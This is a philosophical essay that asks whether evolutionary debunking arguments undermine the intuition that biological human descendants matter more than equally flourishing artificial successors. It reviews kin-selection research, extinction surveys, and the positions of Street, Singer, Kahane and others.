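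The researchers tested their theory on more than 600 people, including 154 students who answered questions about altruism toward their siblings. The students said how many favors they had done each sibling in the past month and, on a scale from 0 to 6, how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. The researchers added the two answers to get a score for each of 287 sibling pairs.

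In the 185 pairs where the student had not seen their mother with the newborn sibling, altruism rose with the number of years the siblings had lived together (correlation 0.41). In the other 102 pairs, altruism was high however long they had lived together (correlation 0.05). It took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to produce as much altruism as seeing the newborn with their mother did on its own. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the mind keeps an estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, which they call a kinship index, and bases it on the newborn cue rather than years of living together when that cue is available.

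They also had to show that the years together did not simply indicate a happy family. The number of years did not predict how generous the students were in general, but it did predict how disgusted they felt at the thought of sex with that sibling. This makes sense if the mind is using those years to estimate relatedness, because inbreeding is harmful. Earlier anthropologists had found that unrelated children who grow up together, for instance in the same crèche, are less likely to marry each other.

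The paper's main text concludes that years together predict the outcomes better than beliefs about who is related. That holds for sexual disgust but not for altruism toward older siblings. In the paper's supplement, altruism toward them had a correlation of 0.29 with beliefs after controlling for years together, but only 0.12 with years together after controlling for beliefs. So knowing that someone is a relative may matter in its own right. This is hard to confirm because such beliefs are correct about 95% of the time or more, which makes an effect of belief look much like an effect of actual relatedness. The researchers' measure of the newborn cue also required the student to be certain that the two had the same biological mother, although the combined measure predicted altruism better than either of its parts.

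Step-siblings and adoptive siblings make a better test, since they share a home but believe they are not genetically related. The longer students had lived with an older step-sibling or adoptive sibling, the more altruistic they were toward them, with a correlation of 0.38. But with only 22 such pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

### Cues without descent

If kin feeling responds to cues, people can feel it toward anyone who supplies those cues. A baby adopted at birth supplies nearly all of them, since the older children in the family see their mother caring for the newborn and then grow up alongside it. So would a person grown from synthesized DNA, if a family raised her. An artificial child who lived in a household for sixteen years would supply at least the shared upbringing. We don't know whether an artificial body would set off the same response, because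 all the siblings in these studies were human. If it did, people in the artificial history of the matched-successors case might love their artificial children and siblings the same way others love their biological ones.

Distant biological descendants, by contrast, provide no kinship cues. Anna will never share a home with someone born in 2500, and the kinship index that Lieberman and colleagues propose covers only familiar people. Anything she feels for her descendants in that century has to come from believing that they are her descendants. The 0.29 correlation suggests that such beliefs can affect how people behave, but the students in that study held them about siblings they had known for years, so it is little evidence that such beliefs could produce a preference about strangers in another century.

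The claim that kin selection causes these preferences is therefore well supported for love for one's own children and siblings. Extending the claim to distant descendants requires the further assumption that a mechanism for recognizing the people around us also responds to the mere idea of a relative.

### What people think about human extinction

Hamilton's rule does not predict concern for the species. People evidently do care whether humanity survives, but exactly what they care about is less clear.

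Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that extinction should be prevented. The researchers also asked them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants had to say whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who cares most about the future of humanity should choose the difference between the second and third, because people can recover from the loss of 80%. Only about 23% of the main British sample chose it.

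The figure rose to about 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to about 77% when the survivors would otherwise have gone on to build a utopia. Participants seem to have thought mostly about the people who would die unless the question drew their attention elsewhere. The infertility version is the most relevant to descent, because universal infertility ends every family line without killing anyone. Even then, about half did not think that losing the last 20% made the greater difference, though this doesn't mean they were indifferent to it. And because the survey did not include any successors to take humanity's place, those who minded extinction most may have been concerned about losing a good future, regardless of who would have lived in it.

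A preference for the species, where it exists, has at least four possible explanations. It could be kin feeling that has spread beyond the family, loyalty to a group, a response to beings who resemble us, or something people learn from their culture.

### Kin feeling beyond the family

People speak of the human family, and preachers and revolutionaries call strangers their brothers. Perhaps the feeling that evolved for relatives extends to everyone we think of as a relative. This would be an error only in the sense that the feeling didn't evolve for that purpose.

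The cues might partly explain attachment beyond close family. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that hunter-gatherers, whose bands split up and came together again, would have spent some of their childhood with more distant relatives and so felt a weaker version of the bond toward them. That could explain attachment to a village, but not to eight billion people, almost all of whom Anna will never meet. Her attachment to the rest of humanity would have to depend on belief.

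But loyalty based on common ancestry ought to extend beyond our species, since chimpanzees and, more distantly, oak trees are our relatives too. Someone whose loyalty stops at *Homo sapiens* must be relying on another idea, such as who counts as one of us, and that idea may explain most of their preference for the species.

### Jaquet's argument from tribalism

In *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021), the philosopher François Jaquet offers a debunking argument against the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. He attributes this belief largely to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favor members of one's own group. He distinguishes tribalism from the tendency to favor kin, which he thinks explains our sense of duty to our families. Tribalism instead helped people cooperate in societies of a few thousand, where many members had never met. Our ancestors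 lived in such societies for at least 50,000 years.

On this account, people first notice a division between groups, then sort individuals into "us" and "them" by markers such as language, clothing or skin color. Finally, they favor their own side and come to believe its members deserve it. Even a random division can start this process. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel openly divided people into two groups at random and had them hand out money. Participants would accept less for their own group if that kept it further ahead of the other.

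Jaquet argues that our treatment of animals fits the same pattern. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals, and it takes a lot of schooling to persuade them otherwise. When researchers asked British participants to match names with animal words such as "pet" and "wild" or human words such as "person" and "citizen", they linked the animal words with French names more often than with English ones. People who favor humans over animals are also more likely to hold racist, sexist and homophobic views, which suggests to Jaquet that these prejudices all stem from tribalism.

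Not all of this evidence supports the conclusion. The experiment with names indicates that people think of foreigners as a little like animals, but Jaquet needs to show the converse, that people think of animals as they think of foreigners. The link with sexism is also awkward for him, since men and women have always belonged to the same tribes. People who are comfortable with some groups ranking above others could hold all of these prejudices without any loyalty to their own group. Jaquet also cites the fact that people sympathize more with animals that resemble us, which he says is because those animals seem closer to our group. But the resemblance alone might produce the sympathy.

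Jaquet treats tribalism as one of two causes of the belief in human superiority. In earlier work he argued that people who love animals but eat them feel an uncomfortable conflict, and relieve it by deciding that animals don't matter much. He proposes subtracting what each cause adds to our confidence in human superiority, and thinks the remainder is probably below one half. That calculation works only if the two contributions don't overlap, and nobody has measured either. The conflict over meat also has no equivalent in the choice between successors, although people who profit from the labor of artificial minds might one day find it similarly convenient to believe that those minds don't matter.

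Tribalism also does not clearly favor biological descendants. Jaquet emphasizes that the basis of a group matters little. The artificial population in the matched-successors case grew up with our languages and books, and language is one of the markers by which people recognize members of their own group. Their human neighbors might well count them as "us" and hostile humans from elsewhere as "them". But an argument about humans and machines makes the division between the two salient. Jaquet makes the same point about debates on animals, and for that reason suspects that philosophers' intuitions about species are especially unreliable.

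If tribalism explains Anna's preference for the species, an evolutionary debunking argument may still work, because natural selection is still involved. But the debunker could not rely on kin selection and Hamilton's rule, and would have to defend a different evolutionary history. Jaquet notes that psychologists have not settled whether tribalism evolved because it was useful in itself or as a by-product of something else.

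### Resemblance

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, ran an online survey of 3,500 people using photographs of 52 species. Each participant saw 22 pairs of organisms. Some participants chose which organism in each pair they felt better able to understand emotionally, and others chose which they would save if both were in danger of death.

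The more recently a species shared an ancestor with us, the more often people chose it. On the empathy question, the most popular species won 91% of its comparisons and the least popular won 12%. On the question of whom to save, they won 79% and 8%. Scores fell steadily as the common ancestor got older, up to about 600 million years, and then leveled off. People were much less willing to save a tick, and more willing to save an oak, than their empathy for either would suggest.

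Miralles and colleagues propose that people seem to care more about species closely related to humans because those species share more visible features with us, such as a face or a front and a back, and not because Hamilton's rule applies to the whole tree of life. Their data allow a test of this, because starfish and sea squirts are more closely related to us than insects are, but look much less like us. These animals had some of the lowest empathy scores, about the same as those of plants and fungi, so empathy for them followed resemblance rather than descent.

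Kin selection might still be part of the explanation. Some psychologists think people use facial resemblance to recognize relatives, and *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* cites experiments in which altering the resemblance between faces made people more benevolent. Lieberman and colleagues list resemblance, with a question mark, as a possible further cue. But Miralles and colleagues think that human features in animals engage the abilities we use for dealing with people in general. People need to read the faces of anyone they have to cooperate with, related or not.

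If people respond to resemblance, they will not reliably favor descendants. They might favor a machine with an expressive face and a warm voice over a great-great-grandchild who had become a disembodied upload or had engineered away her face. Resemblance would also give Anna no reason to prefer her descendants to the people grown from synthesized DNA, who look exactly the same.

### Culture

People could also learn to favor humanity from stories, religion or school. Ragusa's (2025) review, *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, attributes the preference for closely related species to both resemblance and culture. Children's books are full of mammals, while snakes and insects appear less often or as villains. According to Ragusa, people often feel more compassion for octopuses after learning how clever they are, and for fish after learning how they look after their young.

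The survey of 52 species supports a role for culture. People's answers about whom to save varied with their diet, their number of pets and their views on hunting. These factors generally affected those answers more than the ones about empathy, as we might expect if ethical convictions modify a more spontaneous reaction. Miralles and colleagues also found no sudden drop in empathy that could explain the sharp moral lines people draw, for instance between animals and plants or between humans and all other organisms. They associate the line around humans with the Abrahamic religions and with humanism. If our perceptions change gradually across species, the sharp lines must come from something else, and teaching is an obvious candidate. Jaquet's evidence about young children counts against this, since they separate humans from animals before anyone has taught them much about it.

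Culture and evolution can both contribute to a preference for the species. A culture could direct an evolved affection for family toward the species, as when a speaker asks an audience to think of their grandchildren. But the more this preference depends on culture, the less an appeal to natural selection can debunk it. A critic would instead have to show that the cultural teaching had nothing to do with the truth, and the same challenge would apply to successionism, which people also learn from one another.

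### Isolating descent

None of the experiments described here varies descent while holding everything else equal, as the matched-successors case does. The comparison involving step-siblings comes closest, but it includes few of them and concerns the family. Comparisons between humans and animals vary mind, body and way of life together. The survey on extinction doesn't compare humans with any other beings.

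A better experiment would ask people to choose between kinds of successors about whom the four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Ordinary descendants or people grown from synthesized DNA | Ordinary descendants or artificial minds raised among us | Descendants changed beyond recognition or people grown from synthesized DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin feeling beyond the family | Ordinary descendants | Ordinary descendants | Changed descendants |
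| Group loyalty | No preference, if both count as "us" | Depends on whether the artificial minds count as "us" | Whichever seems more like "us" |
| Resemblance | No preference | Ordinary descendants, unless the artificial minds seem just as human | People grown from synthesized DNA |
| Culture | Depends on what people have learned to value | Depends on what people have learned to value | Depends on what people have learned to value |

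The choice most people discuss, between our descendants and artificial minds, is the least useful of the three for distinguishing kin feeling, group loyalty and resemblance, because all of these motives can favor the descendants. The choice in the last column distinguishes them better. Suppose Anna's descendants have turned themselves into something like intelligent coral, and the alternative is a population of ordinary-looking people with no ancestors, just as happy and wise. If she chooses the coral because it is descended from us, she cares about descent. If she chooses the people, her preference for the species does not depend on descent, and an argument that debunks kin feeling would not affect it.

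## The debunking argument, premise by premise

Suppose that Anna chooses the coral. She also prefers the human future in the matched-successors case, and when a friend asks why, she answers that our own descendants obviously matter more. She can't say that they would be happier or wiser, because the case rules that out. It just seems to her that descent counts. The evolutionary debunking argument against her belief goes like this:

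1. Natural selection explains why it seems to Anna that biological descendants matter more than other successors who are just as happy and wise.
2. Natural selection is off track on this question, because it would have made descent seem important to her whether or not it is.
3. Nothing else supports her belief that descent matters.
4. Therefore her belief is unjustified.

The steps are the same whether her belief is agent-neutral or agent-relative.

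The conclusion leaves open whether descent matters. If you find that your thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, you lose your reason for thinking that the room is at 20 degrees, but the room may still be at 20 degrees. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, contrasts it with a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a working thermometer that reads 15. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, complains that even philosophers who defend debunking sometimes write as though it could refute a moral principle. Successionists therefore cannot use the argument to show that descent is morally irrelevant, but at most that Anna has no good reason to think it relevant.

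The usual form of the argument, as Levy and Levy lay it out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, concludes that a belief is unjustified because its cause is off-track, without the premise that nothing else supports the belief. The argument needs that premise because people often come to a belief for a bad reason and later find a good one. A mathematician might first believe a theorem because of a dream and then prove it. Showing that dreams are a poor guide to mathematics would not make her belief unjustified, since she now relies on the proof.

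### From Darwin to Singer

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people growing up under the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women, he wrote, would then think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered the following year that a "superior bee" would surely aspire to a milder solution to the population problem. He seems to have meant that a bee able to reason would not have to accept whatever moral opinions suited its hive. Darwin doubted that the solution would be milder, since many human societies had kept their numbers down by killing baby girls.

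The bees are disturbing because they suggest that our moral opinions depend on an accident of ancestry. Mogensen compares such accidents to the tail of a whale. Whales have horizontal flukes, while fish have upright tails, because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Horizontal flukes have no special advantage where whales live. Mogensen thinks that this arbitrariness is plausibly the original worry about evolution and morality, and that a debunking argument can succeed only by appealing to it. Most recent debunkers appeal instead to the fact that moral truth played no role in natural selection, and so does the argument against Anna.

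Kin-favoring is widespread among animals, but it may still be an accident of how a species reproduces. Sea urchins release their eggs and sperm into the water and never meet their young. Selection could not have made them affectionate parents, because they cannot tell their own larvae from those of other urchins. If sea urchins had evolved intelligence instead of us, they might have found our attachment to our descendants as odd as we find the duties of Darwin's bees.

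Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, used this worry to argue against partiality. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) argues that kin selection explains why most people in most periods have thought it right to put their families first. He accepts that such wide agreement might look like evidence that the duty is self-evident, but says this idea "loses credibility" when we learn what explains the agreement. Philosophers normally criticize one moral intuition by appealing to another, which makes it hard to criticize the most basic ones. Singer compares this to trying to raise the world with a lever when there is nowhere to stand. An explanation of where our intuitions came from can give us somewhere to stand, because it belongs to science and not to ethics.

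In a 2005 article, "Ethics and Intuitions", Singer extended the strategy to other intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would refuse to push a man in front of it to save the five. Singer suggested that our ancestors could kill with their hands but had no trolleys to divert, so they evolved a strong aversion only to killing by hand. He saw no moral importance in the difference between the two methods.

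Singer had already noticed a danger in this strategy in 1981, when he asked whether we would have discredited all our ethical principles if they all turned out to be relics of our evolutionary or cultural history.

### Street's challenge to moral realism

Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that a moral realist has no good way to stop the debunking. She lists six judgments that people accept in very different cultures. Two are about family: that we have greater obligations to help our own children than to help complete strangers, and that we have a reason to do whatever would promote a family member's interests. The rest concern our own survival, gratitude, altruism and the punishment of people who harm us. Street attributes the two about family to kin selection. People could conceivably have believed that they owed more to strangers than to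 their own children, but anyone who acted on that belief would have left few descendants.

She also imagines that we had evolved more like other species. If we had evolved like lions, males would often feel called upon to kill cubs that were not their own, and the mothers would not resent them for long. If we had evolved like the social insects, we might think our own survival good only insofar as it helped the community. Our considered moral opinions would presumably have been different too.

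Street then asks the realist whether natural selection had anything to do with the moral truth. If the realist says no, then relying on our moral judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could object, in the spirit of Sidgwick's superior bee, that we have spent thousands of years correcting our moral judgments by reflection. Street replies that reflecting on a moral judgment means testing it against other moral judgments, and that selection influenced those as well.

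The realist could instead say that selection did favor people who could grasp moral truths. That is a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. On her account, the judgment that kin deserve special treatment worked rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It made our ancestors look after their relatives, which spread their genes whether or not the judgment was true. This explanation is simpler because it does not require independent moral truths, and it explains more clearly why people make these particular judgments and not others.

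Street rejects moral realism to avoid the conclusion that most of our moral judgments are mistaken, which she finds far-fetched. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, then evolution shaped what is morally true for us by shaping those attitudes. On one such view, Anna has reason to favor human descendants if she would still think so after reconciling all her values. Street's argument therefore gives Anna no special reason to abandon that judgment while keeping her other moral ones.

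A critic of the preference for descendants needs an argument that discredits the kin-favoring intuition but not morality in general. Such a critic keeps moral realism and has to explain why the evolutionary pressures that led us to favor kin did not distort our other moral beliefs just as much.

### Whether natural selection produced the belief

The experiments on rescue, pain and siblings support a link between kin selection and favoritism toward close relatives, but Anna's belief concerns strangers five centuries from now. In addition, Street doubts that people inherit moral beliefs genetically. She thinks selection acted directly on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels toward feeding its chicks. Humans later became able to put such feelings into words and to endorse or reject them.

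The evolutionary explanation of Anna's belief therefore has three stages. Selection gave her ancestors an affection for the relatives around them. That affection became attached to the idea of humanity's descendants. Anna then turned the resulting feeling into a judgment about what matters. The evidence is good for the first stage but thin for the other two.

Levy and Levy argue that the details of a debunker's evolutionary explanation matter, while some philosophers think they matter little so long as some evolutionary explanation is likely to be true. If a debunker shows only that natural selection might explain a belief, they have established only that the belief is unjustified *if* natural selection does explain it. The argument then loses the authority of science. Philosophers have always been able to raise the bare possibility that we are wrong about morality, and evolutionary debunking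 was meant to do better by showing that something actually went wrong.

Levy and Levy check whether the science supports two well-known debunkers, Street and Richard Joyce. Joyce's argument concerns our capacity to make moral judgments at all. In his account, people who regarded cooperation as a duty found it easier to resist the short-term benefits of cheating, and so did better in the long run. Levy and Levy point out that people must also resist temptation to store food for the winter. The same reasoning would then explain our beliefs about what is prudent, and perhaps about what the evidence supports. If a debunker undermined our beliefs about what the evidence supports, that would also undermine the scientific case for debunking.

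They also question whether all humans have a distinct moral sense. Early studies found that American children could tell moral rules from conventions at about age three. In some later studies, the distinction did not appear until the late teens, and people in different cultures drew it in different places. For instance, Brazilians judged certain unusual sexual acts immoral, while Americans found them distasteful but merely unconventional.

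This evidence is a bigger problem for Joyce than for Anna's critic. The critic only has to show that selection favored partiality toward kin, which many animals display without a moral sense. But Levy and Levy are right to ask for an actual explanation, and nobody has yet shown how affection for family would become a belief about the species.

The critic could argue more broadly that every plausible source of Anna's belief is off track. The belief might come from kin feeling, tribal loyalty or a response to creatures that look like us, and none of these depends on whether descent matters. Levy and Levy would not count this argument as evolutionary debunking in the distinctive sense, but it could undermine her belief just as much.

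Culture is harder to dismiss as a source of belief, because people also teach each other good arguments. Singer does attempt to debunk one related belief on cultural grounds, the belief that all human life is sacred and no animal life is. He attributes it to the Jewish and Christian teaching that only humans are made in God's image and have immortal souls, and says that people who reject those religions should re-examine it. But someone who accepts the teaching would not consider it off track to learn it from a priest.

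### Ultimate and proximate causes

Even if natural selection explains why Anna has the belief, moral insight might be part of the explanation too. Biologists distinguish ultimate causes, which lie in a species' evolutionary history, from proximate causes, which operate within an individual's lifetime. Mogensen stresses that the two kinds of cause don't compete. The First World War broke out in the summer of 1914 both because an assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and because alliances tied the great powers together. Similarly, a black-headed gull clears broken eggshells from its nest because their white lining attracts predators that would eat the chicks, and a biologist could also explain the behavior by describing what triggers it in the gull's surroundings and nervous system.

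Natural selection explains why we have eyes, but I believe a bus is coming because I can see it, and that belief tracks the truth. Anna's critic therefore needs more than an evolutionary explanation that leaves out moral truth. The critic also has to examine how people come to favor relatives during their own lives, and whether anything in that process responds to moral truth.

The known cues to kinship within a family include years of living together and the sight of one's mother with a newborn. These cues are good evidence of who is related to us, but they have no bearing on whether relatedness matters. The critic therefore has a strong case if Anna's feeling about distant descendants extends feelings that such cues produced. If she instead reached her view by an argument, the process may well track the truth, but then she is no longer relying on the intuition, and we should examine the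 argument.

### What an off-track intuition is worth

An intuition is evidence that descent matters only if Anna would be more likely to have it if descent mattered than if it didn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets us calculate how much evidence it is. Write D for the claim that descent matters and I for the fact that Anna has the intuition. Then

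P(D given I) = P(I given D) × P(D) / [P(I given D) × P(D) + P(I given not-D) × P(not-D)]

Suppose that before consulting her intuition, Anna has no idea whether descent matters, so P(D) is 0.5. The table gives her confidence in D after she consults her intuition, for three made-up pairs of probabilities.

| Chance of the intuition if descent matters | Chance of the intuition if it does not | Anna's confidence that descent matters |
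|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In the first row, her intuition is very reliable, so she should be nearly certain. In the last row, she was bound to have the intuition whether or not it was true, so her confidence should stay at 0.5. In the middle row, the intuition is slightly sensitive to the truth, and her confidence should be (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5), or about 0.54. This is barely higher than 0.5, so an intuition can be nearly worthless as evidence even if it is somewhat sensitive to the truth.

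The probabilities represent degrees of confidence, so the calculation makes sense even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. Anna can be unsure whether descent matters, just as she can be unsure whether a large number is prime. A realist might still argue that the two chances differ, for instance because some third factor explains both why selection favored the belief and why it is true.

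When Anna discovers that her intuition is off track, her confidence should fall only to where it would have been without the intuition. If that is 0.5, she should stop believing that descent matters, without concluding that it doesn't. If independent reasons already put her at 0.9, she should stay there. So the debunker also has to show that nothing else supports her belief.

How much it helps Anna that many people share her intuition depends on whether they arrived at it independently. In the middle row, one person's intuition raises the probability to 0.54, and ten people's independent intuitions would together raise it to about 0.85. But if they all have the intuition because they inherited the same disposition from the same ancestors, their agreement adds almost nothing. That supports Singer's suspicion of the near-universal belief in putting family first.

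### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's test

Singer, who had become more open to objective truth in ethics since 1981, returned to the subject with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They started from a problem that had troubled Sidgwick, to whom pursuing one's own good seemed as rational as pursuing the good of everyone. He could find no way to decide between the two when they conflicted. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolutionary considerations settle the conflict in favor of impartiality.

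They accept much of Street's challenge. Natural selection did not track the truth of most of our moral beliefs, so many of those beliefs are unjustified. But they think that some intuitions escape, and in a 2014 book, which Davies (2015) quotes, they give three conditions for trusting an intuition as far as it is possible to trust one:

1. Careful reflection leaves us convinced that it is self-evident.
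2. Other careful thinkers independently agree.
3. There is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or of some other process that does not track truth.

The belief that we should give priority to our own families does reasonably well on the first two tests. Many people find it obvious on reflection, and many careful thinkers have agreed, although agreement that comes from a common inheritance is hardly independent. It fails the third test because it is what we would expect kin selection to produce.

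Kahane points out that an intuition that misses one of the conditions for the *highest* reliability might still be fairly reliable. To argue against partiality, de Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore need the stronger claim that an off-track origin makes an intuition unreliable. The calculation for Anna supports that claim only when the intuition would be about as likely to arise if it were false as if it were true.

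Kahane also thinks that egoism, the view that each of us should pursue *only* our own good, is the wrong target for the debunking argument. Our distant ancestors lived in small, close communities where a strict egoist would probably have done badly. Evolution more plausibly explains why we give priority to ourselves and our kin. If so, the argument works better against favoring one's family than against the egoism that troubled Sidgwick.

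De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that universal benevolence meets all three conditions. Following Sidgwick, they derive it from the claims that a rational being should aim at the good in general and that, from the point of view of the universe, nobody's good matters more than anybody else's. They conclude that each of us must give another person's good the same weight as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it.

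Natural selection could hardly have favored this belief for its effects. A creature that fully acted on it would give no extra weight to its own survival or to its children, and would leave fewer descendants than its selfish neighbors. So de Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that the belief comes from reason. Believing Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anybody survive either, but the ability to reason did, and it eventually led mathematicians to the theorem. They propose that selection could not easily have produced minds that reasoned well about food and danger but could not reason about higher mathematics or ethics.

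Street had anticipated this kind of reply. She argued that if our ability to grasp moral truths is a by-product of some other ability, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that by-product led us to correct moral beliefs. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that reason is a special case, because we should expect a general capacity to reason to find truths that have no practical use.

Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, objects that we might have come to believe in universal benevolence as a side effect of an ability that evolved for other purposes. If so, we can explain the belief without supposing it to be true. Showing that selection did not directly favor a belief therefore does not show that the belief came from insight.

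The preference for the species makes Hauskeller's objection more pressing. In the matched-successors case, preferring the human future gives Anna's genes no advantage over anyone else's, so selection could not have favored that preference for its effects either. If a lack of reproductive benefit were enough to show that a belief came from reason, it would show this of her belief as well as of universal benevolence. To avoid that conclusion, the debunker has to argue that her belief is a by-product of kin feeling or tribal loyalty. But the debunker must then take equally seriously the possibility that universal benevolence is a by-product of something other than insight, such as sympathy that has spread beyond the people it evolved for.

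Davies questions whether universal benevolence is self-evident. From the point of view of the universe, everyone's good might be equally important because none of it is important at all. In that case, aiming at the good in general would not commit us to caring about other people's good, or even our own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also need the claim that each person's good has positive objective value, which Davies does not find self-evident.

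Anna's critic doesn't need universal benevolence to show that her belief is unjustified. If her intuition doesn't track the truth and she has no other reason for the belief, it is unjustified even if rival principles are no better supported. The critic does need an impartial principle to conclude that Anna should be indifferent between the two futures. Kahane argues that the critic would also need a defensible belief about what is good for people, and that the same test threatens even the belief that suffering is bad.

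### Weighing intuitions about species

Philosophers who write about animals have long had a similar dispute. Singer holds that we must give equal weight to similar interests, whatever species they belong to, and that failing to do so is a prejudice like racism. Shelly Kagan, without fully endorsing the opposite view, points out that a person might simply find it intuitive that human pain matters more because it is a human's. Singer relies on intuition too, for example when he draws a moral line between creatures that can feel and things that can't. Kagan concludes that neither side is more entitled to its intuition.

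Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, replies that intuitions deserve different weights depending on where they came from. Disgust, for example, evolved to protect us from parasites and spoiled food, and later came to influence our moral judgments. When someone condemns a harmless act because it disgusts them, we have reason to discount the verdict. Hopster thinks intuitions favoring our own species are especially suspect because they are self-serving. They benefit the people who have them whether or not they are true.

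He calls the psychological evidence preliminary and does not think a majority preference for humans would settle the matter. He suggests investigating whether people favor humans in quick judgments but become more impartial after sustained reflection. If they do, that would be a reason to trust the quick judgments less.

Hopster's charge of self-interest is much stronger against intuitions about animals than against Anna's preference. People who eat meat benefit every day from believing that a pig's suffering counts for little. Anna will have been dead for centuries by the time the matched populations exist, and she gains nothing from preferring one of them. Someone who builds AI for a living may benefit more from the intuition that descent is unimportant. If we discount intuitions for being self-serving, we have to check the successionist's as carefully as Anna's.

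### What an impartial utilitarian would prefer

The argument bears on whether to delay AI development until we can make it safer. A common case for delay is that human extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could contain, so even a small reduction in the risk would be worth years of lost progress. This reasoning works well for an asteroid that would leave the Earth lifeless, but it may not work for AI, because AIs that displaced us might build their own civilization with as many happy lives as ours would have had.

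An impartial utilitarian counts the happiness of every sentient being equally, so she has no inherent preference for a future of biological humans over a future of AIs. She could still favor delay, because the AIs might not be conscious or might lead miserable lives, and because a violent takeover would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But someone who thinks replacement would be a catastrophe even if nobody died early and the AIs flourished needs a further reason, and the importance of biological descent is an obvious candidate. A successful debunking argument would remove the intuitive support for that reason.

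In the matched-successors case, the utilitarian is indifferent between the two futures, but Anna can still prefer the human one even if she accepts the debunking argument completely. She would then assign a probability of 0.5 to the view that descent matters, which is enough to favor the human population as long as she sees no reason to think that descent counts *against* a population. However, she should be willing to give up less for human descent than before. For example, she may once have been certain that it was worth as much as making everyone's life 10% better. If she now gives that view a probability of 0.5 and weighs the possibilities by their probabilities, she should switch to the artificial population once its members' lives are more than 5% better.

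## Whether the argument also undermines impartial ethics

Natural selection may explain the moral beliefs of a successionist who uses the debunking argument against Anna just as well as it explains hers. Suppose Boris hopes artificial minds will succeed us because they would suffer less than our descendants. He tells Anna that she values descent only because evolution made her ancestors love their kin. She can reply that he thinks suffering is bad only because evolution made his ancestors avoid injury. If that makes her belief unjustified, his seems unjustified too.

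### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane developed this reply into a dilemma for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who think that evolution discredits partiality but not universal benevolence. It goes roughly like this:

1. Universal benevolence tells us to give everyone's good equal weight, but not what anyone's good consists of.
2. To act on it, we need beliefs about what is good or bad for individuals, such as the belief that pain is bad.
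3. Natural selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality.
4. If such an explanation makes a belief unjustified, we lose both partiality and the belief that pain is bad, and universal benevolence no longer guides us.
5. If the belief that pain is bad can survive such an explanation, so can partiality.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves wrote that universal benevolence is "empty of content" without a theory of well-being. Kahane supports the third step by quoting Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. He adds that selection could not have favored partiality by itself. The belief that I should put my children first affects what I do only if I have some idea of what is good for them. A devoted parent who thought burns were good for children would have had few grandchildren. So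 anyone who explains partiality by natural selection already assumes that selection shaped our beliefs about pain.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, none has an advantage, and we can go back to comparing them on other grounds. Kahane answered with the example of cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to arguing about why he is.

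Evolution also explains belief in some theories of well-being much better than belief in others. It is hard to see how selection could have favored the view that the best life consists of celibate communion with God. If we trusted only the beliefs that evolution can't explain, we might impartially promote asceticism for everyone and see nothing wrong with pain.

The dilemma is a serious problem for Boris, who favors artificial minds because they would suffer less. It is less of a problem for someone who is merely indifferent between the two populations in the matched-successors case. Those populations are alike in every valued respect, so both have the same amount of whatever is good for individuals, unless having human ancestors is itself good for a person. Universal benevolence therefore supports indifference even if we have no idea what well-being is. But real successors would differ from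 our descendants in many ways, and we would have to know which differences were good.

### Whether pain is a special case

To escape the dilemma, Boris must defend the belief that pain is bad without also protecting partiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer offered such a defense in their 2014 book, quoted in *Evolution and utilitarianism* (Jaquet 2018). Pain already motivates us to avoid it, they say, so our ancestors gained nothing by also believing that it was bad. Jaquet, who wants to defend utilitarianism, finds this unconvincing because the belief could be a by-product of an evolved dislike of pain. Disgust already motivates most people to avoid incest, yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution does debunk the belief that incest is wrong. Their defense would also protect partiality, since parents who love their children don't need a moral belief to motivate them to feed their children.

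Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, suggests that the earliest creatures to feel pain may have hated it before injuries caused pain, because pain is bad and even simple animals can somehow tell. Mutations would then have made some of them feel pain when injured, and these animals would have avoided injury and left more offspring. Street and Kahane, by contrast, seem to assume that injuries hurt from the beginning, and that selection then favored animals that hated pain. If Bramble is right, our hatred of pain did not arise because it was useful.

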